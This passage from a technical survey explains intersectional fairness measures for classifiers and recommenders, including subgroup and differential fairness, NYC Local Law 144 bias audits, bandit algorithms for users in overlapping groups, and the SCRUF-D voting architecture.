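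A third approach ignores relevance and compares what the lists contain. In *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*, Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025) found that four recommenders were about equally precise for women and men but showed more romance to women and more action films to men. Their method penalises differences between women's and men's lists in the share each genre receives, which amounts to encouraging independence between sex and genre. In *Bias vs Bias Dawn of Justice*, Kheya et al. applied category-aware re-ranking to age and occupation as well as gender. Equal shares can make recommendations less useful when tastes differ. When Taturyan and colleagues ran the penalty from *Unmasking Gender Bias* on MovieLens, it closed the gap in romance by halving women's utility in that genre.

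In practice, equalizing exposure can also make recall less equal. Wang and colleagues fed ITFR's rankings into two re-ranking methods designed to give each item group equal exposure. On Tenrec, re-ranking made recall across the cells markedly less equal, though the results were still better than when the same methods started from BPR. A platform that promises suppliers equal exposure could therefore lose some of ITFR's improvement in equality of recall.

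### More cells, and users who fit none

ITFR requires each user's group label during training, and the number of cells grows quickly as attributes are added. Adding three age bands to the MovieLens test raised it from 12 to 36. With 36 cells, ITFR still reduced the variation from 0.217 to 0.102, but with 12 cells it had reached 0.065. The method also compares all the cells with one another, which takes 144 comparisons for 12 cells and 1,296 for 36. Crossing all the sexes, age bands, occupations and genres in MovieLens would create more than 5,000 cells for about 6,000 users.

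The smallest cell in the Tenrec experiments held 1.5 per cent of the clicks, or about 2,000. In much smaller cells, ITFR would have too little data to estimate how training on one cell affects another, but the experiments did not test cells that sparse.

Requiring that groups do not overlap also removes much of the catalogue. MovieLens-1M has 3,706 films, and the six-genre test used 1,200 of them. Taturyan and colleagues, who used the same genres, kept only films that belonged to exactly one of the six. A horror film that is also a romance does not fit in a single cell, although it might suit the users whom the rule in the example neglects. The same problem arises when users belong to several overlapping groups, which is the subject of *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026).

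Equal recall is only one view of what is fair to users. In a list of 20, a user with 40 relevant romance films cannot have a recall above 0.5, while a user with two relevant horror films can reach 1. Cells whose users have many relevant films therefore have a lower maximum recall, and equalising recall may mean holding other cells down to that level. Some genres may also be harder to predict for everyone. A designer then has to decide whether men who like crime films should get worse recommendations so that horror can catch up. The ε-condition requires this whenever the gap exceeds ε and horror cannot improve any other way.

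## Judging fairness for small intersectional groups

Dividing people by several attributes at once can leave so few in each group that an evaluator can't tell whether a difference between groups comes from an unfair system or from chance. Most fairness definitions proposed for small groups come from research on classifiers. They apply to recommenders if the decision is whether to show someone an item, such as a job.

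### How the groups run out of people

With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2^n combinations, so ten attributes give 1,024 groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count the groups that a European audit might have to cover. Three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities give 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, without including age. If an auditor had records of 10,000 people spread evenly over these groups, each group would contain about four people.

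Suppose that a job site correctly predicts whether a vacancy suits a user for 12 of the 20 people in one group. The observed accuracy, m, is 0.6. A common approximation for the range of true values compatible with a sample of n people is

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where 1.64 is the multiplier for a 90 per cent confidence interval. With 20 people, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.42 to 0.78. With 1,000 people and the same observed accuracy, the range is only 0.57 to 0.63.

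Checking many small groups adds to the problem, because some will do badly by chance and the largest observed gap will be mostly due to chance. If a system is right 80 per cent of the time for everyone and an evaluator checks 100 groups of 20, about three groups will show an accuracy of 60 per cent or less.

### Weighting a gap by the size of the group

A system can treat women and men alike, and Black and white people alike, and still disadvantage Black women, as Crenshaw's argument would suggest. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, even when no one intends it.

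Their remedy is subgroup fairness. A designer cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because the people whom a classifier gets wrong are themselves a group, and any imperfect classifier is unfair to them. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix in advance a collection of groups that simple rules can describe, such as women over 60. For a yes-or-no decision D, the condition is

P(g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g)| ≤ γ for every group g in the collection.

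P(g) is the group's share of the population, the second factor is the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. A parallel version compares false positive rates.

Suppose a site shows a well-paid job to half of its 10,000 users but to none of the 100 users in one group. At the overall rate, 50 members of the group would have seen the job. The group's score is this shortfall divided by the whole population, 50/10,000 or 0.005, so the site passes if the threshold γ is 0.01.

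The weight makes it possible to check the condition. Kearns and colleagues proved that, with enough records, the observed scores are close to the true ones for all the groups at once. The error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of records. It also depends on the complexity of the classifier and of the rules that define the groups, but not on the size of the smallest group.

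Finding the group with the largest fairness violation is also hard. If a system treats a group unusually, membership in that group helps predict the system's decisions. Searching for unfair groups is therefore equivalent to learning to predict decisions from protected attributes, which has no efficient solution in the worst case under standard assumptions. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, however, and Kearns and colleagues use them as an auditor that searches for the group with the largest violation during training. A learner then adjusts the classifier in response. They applied this method to a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes.

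### Comparing groups by ratio

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weight discounts minorities. In their example, a system selects 80 per cent of a majority and 10 per cent of a minority. If the minority makes up a share p of the population, the subgroup fairness score is 0.7p(1 − p). The score falls from 0.175 when the two groups are equal in size to 0.007 when the minority is 1 per cent of the population, although the system treats minority members no better.

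Their alternative, differential fairness, ignores size. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every two intersectional groups s and t that occur in the population,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | s)/P(y | t) ≤ e^ε.

If ε is 0, all groups have identical rates. In the example, the largest ratio is 8, so ε is ln 8, or 2.08, regardless of the minority's size. The definition extends the 80 per cent rule in American employment guidelines, which treats a selection rate below four fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. For selections alone, that rule corresponds to an ε of 0.22. Differential fairness can be much stricter because it covers every outcome, including rejection. If a site accepts 99 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another, it rejects the second group four times as often, so ε is 1.39.

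Limiting the ratios between intersectional groups also limits the ratios between groups defined by a single attribute, because a group's selection rate, like its base rate, is an average of its subgroups' rates.

However, one tiny group can determine ε. If a group has two members and the system selects neither, the observed selection rate is zero and ε is infinite. A common fix adds a small constant to each count before calculating the rates, but the result then depends on the analyst's choice of constant. If the only other group has a selection rate of 0.5, adding 1 gives the group of two an estimated rate of 0.25 and an ε of 0.69, while adding 0.1 gives a rate of 0.045 and an ε of 2.40. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) tested such estimates on samples of up to 2,000 census records with eight attributes. Even in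 the largest samples, the estimates hardly varied with the true level of unfairness.

### From single attributes to intersections

Data on single attributes are much more plentiful, so Molina and Loiseau asked how far they can stand in for data on intersections. They measure the gap between two groups as the size of the logarithm of the ratio between their rates, which is the ε of differential fairness. Suppose that the attributes are statistically independent of one another, both in the whole population and among people who receive the same decision. The gaps then add up:

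u* = max over y of Σ_k u_k(y).

Here u* is the largest gap between any two intersectional groups, and u_k(y) is the largest gap for attribute k and outcome y.

For example, a site shows a job to 50 per cent of white men, 40 per cent of white women, 40 per cent of Black men and 32 per cent of Black women, with the four groups equal in size. Women see it at 0.8 times the rate of men (36 against 45 per cent), and Black users see it at 0.8 times the rate of white users. Measured in natural logarithms, each gap is 0.22 and their sum is 0.45, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.64, the same as the ratio between Black women and white men. A site can therefore meet the 80 per cent rule for each attribute and still fall well short of it for an intersectional group.

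This addition fails for a site that shows the job only to Black men and white women. Both single-attribute gaps are zero, but sex and race are perfectly linked among the people who see the job. Molina and Loiseau accept that real data almost never satisfy their conditions. For a yes-or-no decision, the law of total covariance implies that both kinds of independence can hold only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. The example with a ratio of 0.64 satisfies the conditions among people who see the job, but not among those who do not.

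For the general case, Molina and Loiseau relax the definition. Draw a decision at random, then draw two people independently from those who received it, and let U be the gap between their groups' rates for that decision. A system is (ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair if P(U > ε) ≤ δ. They proved that, for any δ above zero, every system meets this condition with

ε = 2√2 × s*/√δ + max over y of Σ_k u_k(y), where s* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2).

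σ measures how far the attributes depart from independence in the population, and σ_y measures this among people with the same decision. To calculate σ, an auditor divides the frequency of each combination of attributes by the frequency expected under independence, takes the logarithm, and finds the standard deviation across people. The calculation uses the whole sample, so it does not need many members of every group.

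The bound relates single-attribute gaps to intersectional ones, but it is too loose to guarantee much about fairness. With δ at 0.1, its first term is about 8.9 times s*. An s* of 0.1 then adds 0.89 to ε, which allows one group's rate to be 2.4 times another's. Molina and Loiseau also found their bounds loose in tests on 12 selections of attributes from the 1990 US census. The simple sum of single-attribute gaps was reasonably close to the true intersectional gap on average, and closer when they merged some attributes into joint ones where the data allowed. On artificial data, which they describe as one of the worst cases, the sum was close to zero whatever the true gap.

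The relaxed definition can also miss large-scale discrimination. Suppose a site shows a job to 99 per cent of Black men and white women but to 1 per cent of Black women and white men, again with groups of equal size. Of the people who see the job, 99 per cent belong to the two favoured groups, so two people drawn at random from them come from differently treated groups only about 2 per cent of the time. The same is true of the people who do not see it. The site is therefore (0, 0.02)-probably fair, although half of its users almost never see the job. Molina and Loiseau mention a variant that compares each group's rate with the overall rate, which does detect the gap.

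### Three requirements for a measure

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements that a fairness measure for small groups should meet. One of them, minimal justice, is that the standard must not be lower for some groups, especially disadvantaged ones, than for others. Subgroup fairness violates this requirement because it multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group below 1 per cent of the population has no protection, because its gap cannot exceed 1 and the weighted gap is therefore always within the tolerance.

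Consistent conceptualisation requires a measure to apply one idea of fairness throughout. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that Molina and Loiseau's measure fails this requirement, since it defines fairness as equality but permits severe inequality as long as it is rare.

Incentive compatibility means that a measure should not reward an evaluator for collecting less data or a designer for knowingly making wrong predictions. In the paper's example, a system has an accuracy of 0.85 overall and 0.15 in one group. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor collects more data on the group, raising its share to 20 per cent, the weighted gap becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The paper misprints this figure as 0.014, which makes a twentyfold rise in apparent unfairness look twofold. The added data would also lower the overall accuracy, which reduces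 the weighted gap to about 0.11, still 16 times the original.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested the effect by training classifiers on growing samples. When they added members of only one small group, that group's weighted gap rose. This happened for every small group in two datasets and, at least initially, for nearly all of them in two others. When they enlarged the whole sample evenly, the weighted gaps stayed level or fell.

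The objection about incentives is weaker than the one about minimal justice. Kearns and colleagues define a group's share by its size in the population, not in the auditor's data. An auditor who deliberately collects extra records on a minority can therefore weight them to restore the true shares, and the extra data then only make the estimate more precise. Reweighting does not remove the lower standard for groups that are small in the population.

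Himmelreich and colleagues also offer two tests of their own, which ask whether the system serves every group well enough instead of equally well. Both set a minimum accuracy c and compare it with each group's confidence interval. The optimist's test presumes that the system is fair and rejects this only if, for some group,

m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) < c.

The pessimist's test presumes that it is unfair and certifies it only if, for every group,

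m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) > c.

Suppose that the threshold c is 0.7 and the system is right for 12 of 20 people in a group. The optimist's test does not reject the system, because the upper limit of 0.78 is above c, but the pessimist's test does not certify it. If the system is right for 600 of 1,000 people, it fails both tests.

Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's test may discourage further data collection, because larger samples make rejection easier. In their experiments on 18 datasets, the highest c that passed tended to rise as the training data grew, which suggests that the test does not discourage collection. However, they measured accuracy partly on people used for training, so some of the rise may only show that the models had fitted the added records.

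The tests are least reliable for the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the system gets that person right, m is 1 and the margin of error is zero, so the pessimist's test would certify perfect accuracy from a single case. The optimist's test is also unreliable when there are many groups. If all 2,592 groups had a true accuracy of exactly c, about 130 would fail by chance. A standard correction raises the multiplier from 1.64 to about 4.1. The upper limit for the group with 12 correct predictions out of 20 then exceeds 1, so that group could not fail at any value of c. Himmelreich and colleagues present the tests as illustrations and leave the treatment of multiple groups to later work.

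### What finite data can verify

A defender of subgroup fairness can reply that a guarantee without the size weight would be impossible to verify. Kearns and colleagues justify the weight on statistical grounds, and Foulds and colleagues accept that dropping it also removes the assurance that results from a sample will hold in the population.

The reply is right about very small groups. An unweighted guarantee also covers groups with no members in the sample, and the data contain no evidence about them. For groups that are in the sample, measuring a selection rate near 50 per cent to within five points takes about 270 people per group, or roughly 700,000 in total for 2,592 groups of equal size.

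Subgroup fairness, as Kearns and colleagues define it, multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. This weight is steeper than sampling error justifies. The error in a group's rate is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the group's size, so multiplying the gap by the square root of the share would be enough to even out the error across groups. Multiplying by the share itself reduces the scores of small groups much further.

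The group of 100 users never sees the well-paid job. If the site treated them like everyone else, chance would rarely move their rate more than about eight percentage points from 50 per cent. A rate of zero is therefore overwhelming evidence of different treatment, yet the site passes. With a million users and 10,000 in the group, the evidence would be even stronger, but the score would still be 0.005. An auditor's ability to verify different treatment depends on the number of people observed, not on their share of the population.

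In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) chooses the testing method according to group size. For large groups, Ferrara uses a Wald test, which divides the observed gap by its expected sampling error. For small groups, Ferrara uses Bayesian inference, which combines the few available records with a prior assumption to give a range of plausible values. The approach also identifies the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. Smaller disparities fall in a "no-power zone", where the data are insufficient to reject fairness, so a failure to find unfairness is not evidence that the system is fair. The Bayesian results for the smallest groups must still depend heavily on the prior assumption, as do the estimates with an added constant, but the range shows the uncertainty.

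### Searching millions of groups exactly

Better tests do not help if the auditor never examines the worst-treated group. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use an exact solver to search for this group. Yes-or-no variables represent the attribute values that define a group, and the solver searches for the combination that most violates subgroup fairness. If it finishes, it proves that no other group in the collection has a larger violation.

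The experiments used five prediction tasks from California census data. When each group was defined by a list of attribute values, the solver found the group with the largest fairness violation and proved that no group had a larger one. The largest collection of these groups, based on 12 attributes and 138,554 people, had 56,008,799 groups, because a group can leave some attributes open, as "women over 60" does. GerryFair, the earlier software by Kearns and colleagues, defines groups by weighted sums of attributes, which gives a larger collection. The solver ran out of time on that collection, but it still found groups with notably larger violations than GerryFair did. GerryFair could therefore pass a system that is unfair by GerryFair's own definition.

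The solver can also train classifiers. Each time it finds a promising classifier, it searches for a group whose fairness violation exceeds the tolerance, adds a constraint for that group and continues. It never needed more than 47 constraints, and accuracy fell modestly. On new data, violations were mostly less than 1.5 times the tolerance.

A small number of constraints is enough partly because weighting violations by group size exempts nearly every group. In the data with 12 attributes, each person belongs to 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 groups, so the shares of all the groups add up to 4,095. At most 409,500 groups can therefore contain 1 per cent of the people or more. With the tolerance of 0.01 that Němeček and colleagues used in training, more than 99 per cent of the groups pass automatically, however badly the system treats them. An exact search identifies the group with the largest weighted violation,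 but the objection from minimal justice still applies.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Some of these choices are now part of employment law. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers in New York City from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The law can cover software that ranks or recommends candidates, if employers give its output enough weight. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection specifies what the auditor must calculate.

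The central figure is the impact ratio, a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. For tools that score candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the overall median. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for 14 intersectional categories (two sexes by seven racial or ethnic categories). But the auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2 per cent of the data. The published summary must then justify the omission and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

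Two worked examples in the rule show how this exemption works, one for a tool that screens résumés and the other for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit".

| | Résumé screening | Culture-fit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the calculations | 2,571 | 168 |
| Small category | Native American or Alaska Native women | Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women |
| Members | 17 (0.7%) | 4 (2.4%) |
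| Selected, or scored above the median | 7 | 2 |
| Impact ratio | 0.789 | 0.67 |
| Ratio with one more success | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| May the auditor omit the ratio? | Yes | No |

In the résumé example, the exemption lets the auditor omit the ratio of 0.789, the only one among the 14 intersectional categories that would fail the 80 per cent rule. That ratio is weak evidence, since selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90. Yet the auditor must report the ratio for a group of four, in which one person makes the difference between 0.67 and parity. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. A cutoff based on the number of people would suit the statistical problem better than one based on their share. Because the summary must still give the counts and rates, readers can calculate the missing ratios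 and their margins of error.

The culture-fit example also shows why the rule requires intersectional categories. The impact ratio for women is 0.82, which would pass the 80 per cent threshold, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, with three of the 12 scoring above the median.

The law sets no passing score for audits, and DCWP states in its FAQ that the law does not require any specific action based on an audit's results. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* notes that the department has also set no specific requirement for statistical significance. The rule took effect in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.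 New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

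## Learning what to recommend to users who belong to several groups

A recommender has to collect its own data, unlike an auditor, who works with existing records. To learn what users with a rare combination of group memberships like, it must show them items that may be poor choices. Christine Ling and Juba Ziani study this problem in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*. In their model, users arrive one at a time, and each may belong to several groups, such as book clubs. The platform shows each user a list of K items and sees the user's scores for those items only. This is a bandit problem, meaning that the system learns only about the options it tries.

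### Regret as a fairness goal

Regret is the total score that the best possible recommendations would have earned, minus the total that the actual ones earned. If a system keeps making the same mistakes, its regret grows in proportion to the number of users, T. If it learns, regret grows more slowly, for instance in proportion to √T, and the average regret per user shrinks towards zero.

Ling and Ziani use three versions, which differ in whom they count and in what "best possible" means:

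- Total regret counts everyone and compares each user's list with the best list for a person with exactly their attributes.
- Group regret counts the members of one group and compares their lists with the best single list for the whole group.
- Intersection regret counts the users with exactly the same memberships and compares their lists with the best single list for them.

Minimising total regret is efficient, but it can leave one group bearing all the losses from exploration. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, give an example in which a system can show item 1 to groups A and B, but each group also has a better item of its own. The system must try item 1 to find out that it is worse. Group A loses less from these trials because its own item is only slightly better. The policy with the lowest total regret therefore tries item 1 only on group A, and group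 B benefits from the discovery without losing anything. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead minimise the regret of the worst-off group.

The use of group regret as a fairness goal goes back to *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019), which argues that in many settings, such as medicine, people want good treatment for their group rather than equal treatment across groups. Making recommendations worse for one group never lowers another's regret, so a designer with this goal has no reason to equalize groups by treating one worse.

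However, a group's regret can be low while part of the group does badly. Suppose half the members of a mystery club value book X at 1 and all other books at 0, while the other half, who also belong to a science fiction club, value book Y at 1 and all others at 0. Showing everyone the same book gives the mystery club an average value of at most 0.5. A system that always shows X reaches this average, so the club's regret is zero, although people who belong to both clubs never get a book they like. Intersection regret makes this problem visible because it is measured separately for the people in both clubs. If the system instead shows each half its favourite, the mystery club's regret is −0.5 per member.

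In this model, all groups can have low regret at once. Giving every intersection its best list serves each group at least as well as any single list could, so every group's regret is zero or less. This depends on adding up scores, so that a user counts equally in each of their groups. Blum and Lykouris proved that if a group's loss is the plain average of its false positive and false negative rates, two overlapping groups can each have a good predictor while no single system serves both nearly as well. With this loss, an error about someone in both groups may count more in one group than in the other.

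### The cost of ignoring groups

Suppose that two thirds of users value only book A and one third value only book B, each at 1, and that the system shows one book at a time. A group-blind system, as Ling and Ziani define it, uses no information about the user who has just arrived. It can learn from every earlier score, but it has to choose the probability q of showing A without knowing which kind of user will see it. Its expected score is

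(2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = (1 + q)/3,

which is at most 2/3. A system that knows the user's group can score 1 every time. The blind system therefore loses at least 1/3 per user however long it learns, or about 67,000 over 200,000 users.

The blind system reaches its maximum by always showing A, so the minority bears the whole loss. Showing each book half the time would give both groups the same chance of a suitable book but raise the loss to 1/2 per user.

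The same argument applies whenever the best list for the whole population is not the best for some group. If that group makes up a share α of users and its own best list is worth d more to each member, then showing that list only to the group would raise the average value per user by αd.

The same limit applies to a system that is given users' groups if it must satisfy independence, which here means that each list is equally likely in both groups. In the two-book example, requiring independence lowers the highest attainable score by a third.

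"Group-blind" is stricter here than in everyday use because it also excludes the user's own history. The proof applies to a front page that is the same for everyone. An ordinary recommender that ignores gender but uses past clicks may still infer which users prefer B.

### Learning by optimism

All the algorithms that Ling and Ziani compare rely on upper confidence bounds (UCB). For each item, the system calculates an index,

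average score so far + V√(2 ln t / N),

where V is the highest possible score, t is the number of users so far and N is the number of times it has shown the item. It then recommends the items with the highest indices. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains, an index can be high because the item has done well or because the system has rarely tried it, and both are good reasons to show it.

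Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1,000 users have arrived. A book shown 900 times with an average score of 0.6 has an index of 0.72, while one shown 100 times with an average score of 0.4 has an index of 0.77, so the system shows the second book. If that book's average stays at 0.4, its index will fall below the first book's after about 30 more showings.

### One table per intersection or one per group

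The algorithms differ in which users' scores they combine. For each book, Intersection-Fitting UCB averages scores only from users with exactly the same memberships. With eight clubs and 15 books, it could need 2⁸ × 15 = 3,840 averages.

Inner-Outer UCB and Group-Item UCB keep one table per group, plus one for a universal group containing everyone, so they need only 9 × 15 = 135 averages. Inner-Outer UCB makes a list from the table of each group the user belongs to and shows the list with the highest average index. Group-Item UCB gives each item its highest index in any of those tables, so its list can mix items from different groups.

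Suppose a reader belongs to a mystery club and a science fiction club, and the system shows two books. The two highest indices are 0.90 and 0.60 in the mystery table, and 0.80 and 0.65 in the science fiction table. Leaving the universal group aside, Inner-Outer UCB shows the two mysteries because their average index is 0.75, compared with 0.725 for the two science fiction books. Group-Item UCB instead shows the mystery at 0.90 and the science fiction book at 0.80. The two methods make the same choice when the list has only one item.

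| | Averages stored for n items and G groups | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind UCB | n | None; loses a constant amount per user if groups' best lists differ |
| Intersection-Fitting UCB | up to 2^G × n | Average loss shrinks to zero or below for every group and intersection |
| Inner-Outer UCB | (G + 1) × n | None |
| Group-Item UCB | (G + 1) × n | None |

For an intersection that makes up a share α of users, Ling and Ziani proved that the regret of Intersection-Fitting is at most

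V × [4√(2nKαT ln(2T)) + 2nK].

The bound is weak for rare intersections. With 15 books, one recommendation per user and 200,000 users, the bound exceeds the greatest possible loss until an intersection has had about 6,250 visits. Learning may be much faster in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

Some disadvantage for small groups is unavoidable, because a system learns about a group's tastes only when its members visit. No algorithm can guarantee that a group's total regret over its αT visits grows more slowly than √(αT), so the minimum worst-case regret per visit is proportional to 1/√(αT). A group a hundredth the size of another therefore faces ten times as much worst-case regret per visit.

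The methods that pool data by group have no guarantee because a group's table combines data from users with different tastes. Ling and Ziani construct a case in which this mixing causes the system to keep making wrong recommendations permanently.

| Memberships | Share of users | Value of book X | Value of book Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

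Most scores for X in group A's table come from users who belong only to A, so the average there settles at 8/9 or higher. The average for Y cannot exceed 0.6 in any table. The system therefore almost always shows X to users who belong to both groups. These users get nothing from X, but their low scores are too few to correct the average. Showing Y to all of group B would earn 0.11 per arriving user across the platform, but the system earns at most 0.06 from B in the long run.

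An earlier method, from *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023), offers a guarantee for overlapping groups with only one learner per group. The paper covers tasks such as predicting patients' medical costs, where the true cost later becomes known, so the algorithm can check how well every group's learner would have done. A recommender that shows a user a mystery doesn't find out how the user would have responded to a science fiction book, so it can't check every learner this way.

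### Book clubs and board games

Ling and Ziani tested the algorithms in two simulations. The first used real membership patterns from eight clubs on Goodreads, a site for readers, but artificial scores. A reader in several clubs had the average of those clubs' tastes. The second used ratings from BoardGameGeek, a site for board games, and placed users in nine groups by the themes they rated most. Each intersection's average score for each game came from the actual ratings, with no rule linking it to the larger groups' tastes.

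Each main test used 15 items, and the results are averages over five runs. The tests had 200,000 users on Goodreads and 10 million on BoardGameGeek, so the regrets are comparable only within a dataset.

| Average regret per intersection | Group-blind | Intersection-Fitting | Inner-Outer | Group-Item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads, 1 book | 728 | 514 | 44 | 44 |
| Goodreads, 3 books | 1,970 | 813 | 516 | 54 |
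| Goodreads, 5 books | 2,250 | 615 | 1,097 | 13 |
| BoardGameGeek, 1 game | 89,014 | 36,948 | 61,128 | 61,128 |
| BoardGameGeek, 3 games | 155,000 | 37,109 | 76,915 | 74,694 |
| BoardGameGeek, 5 games | 212,756 | 33,921 | 79,981 | 74,248 |

On Goodreads, Group-Item UCB had by far the lowest regret for lists of three or five books. Inner-Outer UCB did worse than Intersection-Fitting for lists of five, probably because it must take the whole list from one club. With a catalogue of 72 books, Inner-Outer UCB again did better than Intersection-Fitting, with a regret of 621 against 2,742, because Intersection-Fitting had many more books to try in every intersection.

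On BoardGameGeek, Intersection-Fitting had the lowest regret at every list length. With 72 games and one recommendation, pooling by group had slightly higher regret than ignoring groups (317,283 versus 306,411).

The design of each simulation favoured the method that won. On Goodreads, averaging the clubs' tastes ensured that a club's data would be a good guide to its intersections. On BoardGameGeek, Ling and Ziani removed games that were popular across many themes, which increased the differences in taste. They also treated an intersection's average rating for a game as its true taste, even if only one person in it had rated the game, so some of the differences between intersections may be noise. The simulations show how each method behaves when its assumptions hold or fail, but not which case is more common among real users.

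### Too little data or the wrong data

The better method depends on how much an intersection differs from its larger groups and how many of its members have arrived. Suppose that scores for a book have a standard deviation of 1 within an intersection, and that the intersection's true average is 0.2 below the club's. An estimate from N of the intersection's own readers is typically off by 1/√N, so the club's average is more accurate until 25 of them have arrived, and their own average is more accurate after that. More data from the rest of the club would not remove the 0.2 error in using the club's average.

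A system could therefore use the group's data until the intersection has enough of its own. Ling and Ziani leave this for future work, but the fantasy sports company Dream11 already uses a related method to choose the sizes of its contests. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which a subgroup keeps its own estimate of a change's effect if the effect is statistically significant, and otherwise inherits the estimate of the larger group above it. In simulations, inheritance reduced regret by 4 to 5 per cent. But the test compares the effect with zero, not with the larger group's effect. If a change benefits the larger group but not the subgroup, the subgroup will usually inherit the favourable estimate however much data it has. The system is also designed mainly to increase revenue, and it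 does not solve the problem of overlapping groups because each subgroup has only one parent.

Another option is to let the system discover which intersections have the same tastes. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Online Regret for Context-Lumpable Bandits*, assume that users' contexts fall into a few unknown blocks, and that all contexts in a block have the same average tastes. These contexts could be intersections. With 256 equally common intersections, 72 items and eight blocks, their regret bound is about 38 per cent of the bound for a separate learner for each intersection, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method keeps total regret low partly by learning less about small blocks. The guarantee allows an error 12.5 times as large for a block with 1 per cent of users as for one with 12.5 per cent.

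### Items, hidden groups and individuals

Ling and Ziani's model does not address fairness to items. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* that ordinary bandit algorithms tend towards "winner-takes-all" exposure. If two albums have click rates of 50 and 49 per cent, such an algorithm eventually shows the first almost every time, whereas exposure in proportion to click rates would be nearly equal. Giving each intersection its own list spreads exposure only as far as tastes differ between intersections. The model also does not limit how often an item can appear or measure how well the system serves each combination of user group and item group.

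The group-aware algorithms require each user's group memberships on arrival, but many platforms don't have this information. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) describes a way to infer sensitive attributes with language models. It does this to make recommendations independent of those attributes, whereas Ling and Ziani's algorithms use memberships to give groups different lists.

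Two readers in the same clubs may have different tastes, but the system treats them alike even if it knows their memberships perfectly. Total regret can therefore keep growing in proportion to T while every intersection's regret per visit falls to zero.

Users who arrive earlier can also get worse recommendations. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Gafni and Markovetzki, 2025) studies items whose quality stays the same for a while, such as a restaurant's daily special. Suppose the quality of each of two dishes is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first visitor tries one and can expect 0.5. The system gives the second visitor the same dish if it scored at least 0.5 and the other dish if not, so the second visitor can expect 0.625. If both visitors belong to the same groups, group and intersection regret add their losses together, so these measures do not show that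 the first visitor could expect less because the system had not yet learned about either dish.

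## Fairness goals as voters: SCRUF-D and microlending

Ling and Ziani's algorithms have the same goal for every group, which is low regret, but a platform may need different goals for different groups. Kiva is an American non-profit through which people lend $25 or more to borrowers, mostly in developing countries. It might want a fixed share of its recommendations to go to neglected sectors of the economy, and a large loan near the top of each lender's list. Kiva could measure progress on the first goal by counting recommendations across all lists, but it would have to check each list separately for the second.

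*Multi-agent Social Choice for Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Burke, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) proposed treating such goals as voters. Its architecture, SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic), draws on social choice theory, which studies how to combine several people's preferences into one decision. Each goal is a separate program, so designers can add or change one without retraining the recommender, whereas constrained optimisation, as in the arXiv prototype, puts every goal into one mathematical problem. Burke and colleagues promise only an improvement on what the recommender would do alone, not a perfect score on every goal.

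### From a lender's arrival to a finished list

Each goal's program, called an agent, has three parts. A metric scores recent recommendations from 0 (totally unfair) to 1 (goal met). A compatibility score, also from 0 to 1, estimates how well the items the agent promotes, called protected items, suit the user who has just arrived. A ranking puts protected items ahead of the rest.

When a user arrives, the system first decides which agents will take part. One way is a lottery in which an agent's chance is proportional to

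(1 − fairness) × compatibility².

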